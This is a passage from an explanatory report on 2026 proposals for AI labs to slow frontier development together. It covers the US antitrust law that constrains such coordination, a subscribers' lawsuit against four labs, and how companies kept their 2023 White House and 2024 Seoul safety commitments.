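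2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Only the second step would amount to coordination among labs, and nobody promised to take it. For the third step, ABC News reported that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

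Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided labs spend it on safety work. An evaluator would therefore have to check both whether a lab had slowed down and how it used the time.

### What the other chiefs endorsed

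Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) pointed out that he did not say what Amodei was right about. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called the plan for evaluators "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through".

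Only Altman's endorsement contained a promise that outsiders could check. Hassabis referred to his own 14 July proposal and did not offer to let evaluators in. He wanted the United States to create an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body, much like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Infobae, labs would hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber and biological risks, deception and weak safeguards. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to sell a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if one seemed necessary.

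Amodei's evaluators would work inside the lab that hired them, while Hassabis's would work outside it, for an organisation under federal supervision. A lab could accept either arrangement and reject the other, so the chiefs' agreement on the direction did not settle the large question of which arrangement to use.

### The talks and the products

The day before the essay appeared, Fortune's editor asked Altman why he did not get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," he replied (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). It was unclear whether the companies would stop some of their work or only slow it, and who would monitor them.

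On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Hindustan Times reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the discussions had been going on since Hassabis published his proposal in July, so Amodei's essay cannot have started them. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) noted that Lehane gave no details of the discussions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that they seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment, so only OpenAI had described the talks.

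Lehane had written earlier in September that OpenAI would work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He said the standards would complement, not replace, mandatory federal safeguards, and that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, InfoCom reported. If Gomez is right, the leading labs have a self-interested reason to agree on standards, though not necessarily on standards that would slow them down.

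The labs meanwhile went on producing new models. OpenAI was bringing out GPT-6.1 Astra in late September when its researchers' concerns halted the rollout, and by 10 November Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. Neither company broke a pacing promise, because pacing in Amodei's sense allows training and releases to continue as long as safety work keeps up. That makes pacing hard to see from outside, since a lab may release a better model within weeks whether or not it has slowed down. An outsider would have to know how fast the lab would otherwise have gone.

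## Antitrust law, and whether a government's presence protects the labs

An agreement among rival labs to slow down might be illegal in the United States, because a promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly resembles the deals that antitrust law treats most harshly. This gives the labs a reason to want a government involved, but an official's presence protects them much less than one might expect.

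### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court has long read the section to cover only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. A plaintiff must therefore show that separate companies made an agreement and that it was unreasonable.

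The agreement does not have to be in writing, and a conversation followed by matching conduct may be enough. But rivals that merely act alike have not made an agreement. Suppose a lab delays a model by two months, and its competitors notice and decide to do the same. Each made its own decision, so this is lawful even if they all watched each other closely. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare allegation of conspiracy are not enough for a lawsuit to proceed. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, such as private talks just before the change, or conduct that would have made no business sense unless the company knew its rivals would follow.

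A one-sided invitation can still lead to an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum price. Every letter named all eight. The Court had no direct proof that the distributors had talked to each other, but it held that knowing the plan depended on the others and joining in was enough for an agreement.

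Hoping that someone will reciprocate does not create an agreement. In 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed publishers' claims that Google had agreed to send them readers in exchange for their content, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. The publishers supply Google rather than compete with it, so the comparison with rival labs is loose.

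A promise that one lab makes alone can also become an agreement once a rival accepts it. OpenAI's charter says that if a careful project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI might lawfully stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two companies could then have a deal to restrict output.

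### Conduct banned outright and conduct weighed case by case

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking about their reasons or effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They look at what the agreement does, its history and why the companies adopted it.

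A safety justification may not count for much even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other works. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's reply that this was "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a lab that relied on this would be taking a risk, because successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

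Sharing threat information is fairly safe under either test. If one lab tells another how an attacker bypassed its safeguards, neither has agreed to make or sell less. The main danger is that the labs might disclose other information too. For example, a warning that a model due in March has a particular flaw also reveals when the model will be released, and rivals could use such dates to coordinate their launches.

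Common testing standards are riskier, though courts would usually weigh them case by case. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can come out. This has happened in other industries. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a plastic rival out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel producers antitrust immunity. Labs would face less antitrust risk if an independent body set the thresholds for published technical reasons and each lab still chose its own release dates.

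A joint slowdown carries by far the most risk, because a court could classify it as a plain restriction of output. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. Amodei's pacing essay suggested that labs might limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Each would limit how rivals develop their products. There is a partial precedent from 1969, when the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of having agreed for years to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, under an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on a public problem. The companies settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

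The risk also grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead shows this with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal contract to pause might be illegal per se. A version in which each lab signs separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead's most worrying point is that a pause needs commitments, notices, checks and consequences for cheating in order to work, and these are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

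This legal risk makes mutual restraint harder to achieve in the two-lab game. With the penalty of 1.5 for racing alone, restraint was a lab's better choice only if it thought the probability of its rival's restraint was above 0.8. Suppose that labs restraining themselves by agreement each face an expected legal cost of 0.25. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.75 instead of 3, and the threshold rises to about 0.89. At a cost of 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, the same as racing alone, so restraint is not the better choice even for a lab certain that its rival will restrain itself.

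### What an official's approval is worth

*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) is the leading case on informal approval. In the 1930s large oil companies in the Midwest bought surplus petrol from small refiners to keep it from lowering prices. Prosecutors charged them with price fixing. The companies replied that federal officials had known about and supported the purchases as part of the government's effort to stabilise the industry. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Justice William Douglas wrote that government employees might have "winked at" the programmes or tacitly approved them, but that this gave the companies no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

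A president's signature is much stronger than tacit approval, but the reasoning seems to carry over. The September accord mentions regular meetings between the companies. If they agreed at one of those meetings to hold back products, Trump's signature on the accord would not make that agreement lawful. Presidential support probably makes a federal prosecution unlikely while that president is in office, but it doesn't make lawsuits by customers or state attorneys general less likely.

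Governments can change the legal position through law. Felstead notes that if Congress required labs to stop development at specified capability thresholds, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy among competitors. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to persuade the government.

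Antitrust risk also depends on an agreement's form. When the US AI Safety Institute made separate testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, each lab made its promises to the agency, not to its rival. This carries less risk than a common text in which competitors make promises to each other. *Interstate Circuit* suggests the risk would be higher if each lab signed only because it knew the other would.

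### The formal routes

Companies that want more than informal approval have four main options.

| Route | Protection | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | Private and state lawsuits; a change of mind by the department |
| 2014 statement on cyber-threat information | Federal agencies say that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise concerns | Private and state lawsuits; agreements on output or release dates |
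| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research; actual instead of triple damages if the companies register it | Any agreement to restrict output |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Conduct outside the approved agreement |

Business review letters suit plans that companies can describe in advance. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that they often take months, which is too slow for a researcher who has just found a flaw that may affect a competitor's model. The research act limits damages only for companies that register a formal arrangement, and much of the useful contact between labs is informal. The act also excludes agreements to limit output, so it doesn't protect a pause. Felstead proposed amending it to allow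 output limits that demonstrably reduce risk, subject to a time limit and review.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing antitrust law, issued the 2014 statement. Some companies had held back from sharing information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies replied that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement did not settle the matter, because they could speak only for themselves. In 2015 Congress passed a law under which sharing certain information for cybersecurity purposes is not an antitrust violation. According to Just Security, the law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of it. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law's wording already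 covers some AI safety research, though he would prefer an explicit provision.

Section 708 offers the broadest protection and requires the most from the government. The president or a delegate must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then bring the companies together and supervise the drafting. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. If sued, a company must prove that it stayed within the agreement, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this route in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

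That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, so using section 708 to hold products back would be new. It would also require an administration willing to declare a threat. Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

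Labs also used to have some general reassurance from guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for deals that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them outdated, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the agencies asked the public in February 2026 whether to revise and reissue them.

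### The request for a waiver

In his September essay Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a footnote he mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", which suggests that either might be enough. After *Socony-Vacuum*, mediation alone would be a poor substitute for a waiver. A waiver for conversations also might not cover the limits on progress that Amodei wanted the labs to agree on.

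Ferguson gave the administration's first public reaction on 15 September, although he said he was speaking personally. He said that if companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A legal analysis on Mondaq also quotes him as telling a Washington audience, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat is a barrier that keeps competitors out. Ferguson worries that new rules would make it expensive to enter the market, while an exemption would let existing companies compete less hard with each other. This is a good argument against a broad exemption, but it has less force against a waiver that covers only exchanges about specific dangers.

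Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber guidance for AI, and that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. No lab had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations.

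The antitrust chiefs of the Biden years did not support an exemption either. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Those laws can punish a careless lab, but they do not establish whether labs may talk to their rivals about timing. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law did not prohibit "legitimate collaboration" on safety. This leaves open which collaboration is legitimate, and a lab's lawyers need to know that before they approve anything.

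The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memo covers how prosecutors will judge companies' internal controls and compliance, so it does not help labs that want to know what they may agree on.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when the heads of the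 other three companies endorsed the essay. It also cites the July petition by lab employees as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

The plaintiffs object to labs collectively restraining competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking the government for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A similar argument won in *Professional Engineers*.

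Proving an agreement will probably be harder. The July petition asked the government to act, which is the kind of joint request *Noerr* protects, and people signed it as individuals. Musk's endorsement committed him to nothing, and Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators does not restrict output. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought the important agreements had not yet been made.

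The plaintiffs can liken the essay to the letters in *Interstate Circuit*, arguing that it was an open invitation that each rival accepted knowing the others had seen it. OpenAI has confirmed that it was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks beforehand, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed work on new models. But each company gave its own reasons for the delays, and the plaintiffs would have to show that a shared plan caused them. They would also have to show that subscribers got a worse product than they otherwise would have, although the plaintiffs can observe only that new models kept coming out.

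So far, the court has dealt with who belongs in the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge then refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even if the labs win, the case supports their claim that, under antitrust law, merely talking about a slowdown in public can get them sued.

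### Does legal doubt prevent useful cooperation?

Supporters of new antitrust protection argue that labs avoid even lawful cooperation because their lawyers cannot be sure it is lawful. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify copying by distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. This suggests the labs' cooperation against copying in 2026 was more limited than it first appeared. Felstead suggests that the same fear may explain why, in a joint exercise in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models only after release, although testing before release might have been more useful.

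Doubt about antitrust law could even keep labs from helping the government. A 2026 executive order asked labs to let officials review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Suppose several labs are willing to offer 90 days, but none wants to wait the extra two months while its competitors launch. They could all agree to wait, but Just Security warns that antitrust fears would probably stop them.

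The opposing view is that existing law already permits most of what the labs need. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. OpenAI took the same view of its own talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within current law, but another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

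Much of the evidence that legal doubt deters cooperation comes from people who would like the law changed. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the labs apart. The labs could have asked Woodward for a meeting before 17 September but did not. However, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Anthropic had publicly asked regulators for guidance by November 2025, so it did not invent the problem for the September essay.

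Each side is right about a different kind of conduct. Labs can probably exchange technical warnings lawfully now, and guidance like the 2014 statement would make cautious lawyers more willing to approve it. Guidance would help much less with a joint slowdown, because a subscriber could still sue.

Two senators and two representatives introduced a bipartisan bill on 23 July 2026 that would go further. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing models, as well as information sharing about serious AI risks, including weapons development and loss of human oversight. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. A court could still stop a delay that was reasonably likely to make the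 risks worse, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

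## The 2023 White House commitments

The commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 raised few of the antitrust problems of a joint slowdown, because none of the companies agreed to hold back a product. They also show what happens to a pledge when the president who arranged it leaves office.

On 21 July 2023, seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The think tank CNAS (2023) considered this meaningful because the seven included most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems.

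Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also reports that officials had consulted 20 other countries about the text. Apple signed in July 2024. Musk's xAI never publicly joined, and in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had asked the company to.

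### What the companies promised

The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, each company promised to:

1. Red-team its own models, with help from outside experts, looking for dangers such as weapons design, hacking, self-copying and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
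3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model.
4. Reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell when sound or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on each major new model's abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
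8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments require tests but no particular response to the results. A company could find that a model helps with weapons design, report this, release the model anyway and still keep all eight promises as written. The introduction to the text says that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release, but this is not one of the eight. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The research organisation GovAI pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the announcement left out how companies should decide whether to release a model or make it open source.

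The scope was narrow too. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text limits it to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day a model is released. Under the first reading, these commitments cover nearly every flagship model released since then, while under the second, they don't cover a lab's new model if a competitor already has a more powerful one.

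The September version, published as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This includes the second-place lab's new flagship. It also gave the promises some effect for the new signatories, several of which had nothing near the frontier. But the same version added qualifications that let companies test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and limit information sharing to what their contracts allowed. Under both versions, a cheaper model that is weaker than the company's flagship is usually exempt.

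The companies stated that they intended the commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so a change of president was not supposed to end them. The text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count, or who would decide.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the full team settled the other 117 by discussion.

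| Signed | Company scores | Group average reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | – |

The study's overall average is 52% in the abstract on the publisher's page, 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53% in the preprint's abstract, and 53.3% in the results section of both versions. Most of the difference between 52% and 53% comes from Palantir. The preprint's full list of points gives Palantir all three points for protecting model weights, but the text counts it among the companies with none. With those points, and one more for Scale AI than the text gives it, the overall average is 53.3%. Without them, it is 52.5%, and the average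 for the September group drops to about 43%. Neither calculation produces 54%. These differences are too small to affect what the study shows.

They matter more for model weights, the promise with the lowest average score. The abstracts give 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, which is correct if Palantir scored no points. The results section gives 22.9%, which is correct if Palantir scored all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three. A zero does not mean a company's weights were easy to steal. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

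The companies did best on watermarking, where the average was 92.2%, but half of them got full marks or close to it without having to do anything. Anthropic, for example, made no models that produced sound or images, so the researchers gave it all four points by default, which is a sixth of its total. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

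The July signatories scored much higher than the September ones. Wang and colleagues thought the more likely reason was that the July group's business already fitted the commitments better. They considered its extra time to publish evidence a less likely explanation, because both groups had had over 15 months.

Scores also varied widely within the July group. Inflection scored 37%, while the other six companies averaged 74.4%. Those six were the entire membership of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, so it is impossible to separate the effect of signing the government's text from the effect of joining the labs' own body. Inflection signed the same text on the same day, did not join the forum and scored no better than Adobe, but one company is weak evidence. Forum membership also earned points directly. Amazon and Anthropic each got two of the 30 points for belonging, or about 7 percentage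 points, compared with a gap of 34 between members and non-members.

### How a company gains or loses a point

In the fourth promise, for example, the companies committed either to set up bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find and report flaws), contests or prizes for their AI systems, or to include those systems in their existing bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues scored these two options as separate indicators.

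Adobe had extended its existing programme to cover Firefly, its image generator. It got the point for including AI systems in an existing programme but not the point for setting up a new one. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept the promise but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got neither point.

Adobe therefore scored 50% on this promise, although it seems to have done what the text asked, since the text says "or". The average across all 16 companies was 34.4%. It would be 50% if either route were enough for full marks, because eight companies had at least one of the two points.

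The scoring may also have been too generous to Google, Microsoft and Meta, which each got at least one point. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that their bounty programmes left out important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety work, told Transformer that the wording was so vague that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

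### What the scores cannot show

The scores measure what companies disclosed, as the Brennan Center's review of the Munich accord did, although only the sixth White House commitment required them to publish anything. A company could also get full credit for work it did badly. OpenAI got every point for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. The researchers could not take this into account under the study's rules.

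They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The study had no comparison group. Wang and colleagues did not score companies that never signed, such as xAI, or the signatories' conduct before they signed. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, but the study cannot show whether it would have met 24 or 10 without the agreement. The automated search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so it could pick up work that began months before the July signing and well over a year before Apple's. Estimating the agreement's added effect requires a different kind of study.

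Much of the conduct would probably have happened anyway. FedScoop wrote that many of the commitments covered issues the companies were probably working on already. All 16 companies, including Apple, got the point for reporting what their models can do. Companies describe their products' abilities to sell them, and Wang and colleagues observed that the market clearly rewards such reporting.

The agreement's effect is easiest to see in the progress reports companies published on it, since they would not have written these without it. Google published one in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024, and FedScoop took them as some evidence that the commitments had made companies more open. But the White House had created no system for monitoring the companies or informing the public. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories of future commitments publish a report after six months, listing what they did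 for each promise. Such reports could also clarify what the companies had changed because of the agreement.

### The pledges after Biden

After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stand by the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that avoided a direct answer, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

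Policy experts told FedScoop they expected the commitments' political force to weaken more than companies' conduct would change. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest, though she also thought compliance and safety would get less priority. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America expected less pressure on companies to be open about training and risks. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered.

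Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not undo the companies' commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out. He probably could not have, because the companies had made the promises themselves. Biden's order had more legal force than the commitments, but it was much easier to undo. The commitments survived without an official sponsor. The announcements are now in an archive of Biden's White House website, under a notice labelling them "historical material".

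In early 2025, Anthropic deleted the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency page, apparently without notice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the change within about a week, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic left other Biden-era commitments, on sexual abuse images, on the page.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour the 2023 commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, which appears to be a rewrite of a TechCrunch article, quotes a company statement to the same effect. In the statement, Anthropic promised to add a section to the page "directly citing where our progress aligns"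 with the commitments.

The episode suggests that a pledge can keep some political force after its broker has gone, provided outsiders are watching and have a public text to compare with what the company does. A small watchdog group got a public answer from a leading lab without government help. But the answer only restated the promise, which is easy to do and doesn't show what the lab did.

By July 2026 a page by Anthropic matched each part of its safety work with related commitments, including the G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and the Munich accord, but matched none of it with the 2023 White House pledges. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had abandoned the pledges, because an earlier version of the page also didn't match them with particular work and only listed them at the end. Anthropic also writes that its commitments overlap considerably, so a newer one can replace an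 older one without much change in what the company does.

The method also continued after Biden's presidency. Of the six companies that signed the accord Trump announced in September 2026, all but xAI had already signed Biden's text.

### Did the pledges lead to law or replace it?

Biden's officials presented the commitments as preparation for law. The July text called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the September announcement called them an "important bridge to government action". In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety likewise hoped that they would lead to something binding.

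Biden issued the executive order in October 2023, about three months after the first companies signed the commitments. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), the order "built on the voluntary commitments". By July 2024 federal agencies had completed many tasks under it, including draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute on preventing the misuse of powerful models. This is only moderate evidence for the pledges' influence, since the White House was describing its own work and had promised an order when it announced the pledges.

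The pledges also served as a model for later voluntary agreements. In September 2024 the White House obtained commitments on sexual abuse images that gave different companies different duties. Wang and colleagues considered this an improvement on 2023, when every company made essentially the same promises whatever its business. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president, called the 2023 commitments "a foundation" for the company's work with policymakers and governments around the world. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in practice.

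The pledges' influence on the laws now in force is harder to establish. Anthropic's framework for complying with California's Senate Bill 53 covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, both of which were promised in 2023. But the California law also requires companies to publish a safety framework, which was not among the 2023 commitments, so at least that idea must have come from somewhere else.

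The opposing case is that the pledges took the place of law. A year after the first signing, Transformer wrote that voluntary commitments were still the main way to implement AI safety measures, and that the United States had no binding rules to make companies follow through. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. If legislators and voters believe the company has acted, they will see less need for a law.

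This argument is weak for the executive branch, because the executive order came so soon after the pledges. It is more plausible for Congress, which never passed the bipartisan legislation that Biden said he would pursue. But Congress also fails to pass many bills on subjects where companies have promised nothing. Showing that the pledges were responsible would require evidence that members of Congress had been ready to act and then cited the pledges as a reason to wait.

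Under the duration clause, the companies promised to keep the commitments until regulation arrived. The clause set no deadline for regulation, so it gave them little reason to press Congress to act. A company that preferred vague promises to binding rules could keep its word for as long as Congress did not regulate.

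## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the laws that followed them

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. The White House commitments, made ten months earlier, did not require this. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the two governments had secured the promises. Neither government took on duties of its own, so the agreement was government-brokered.

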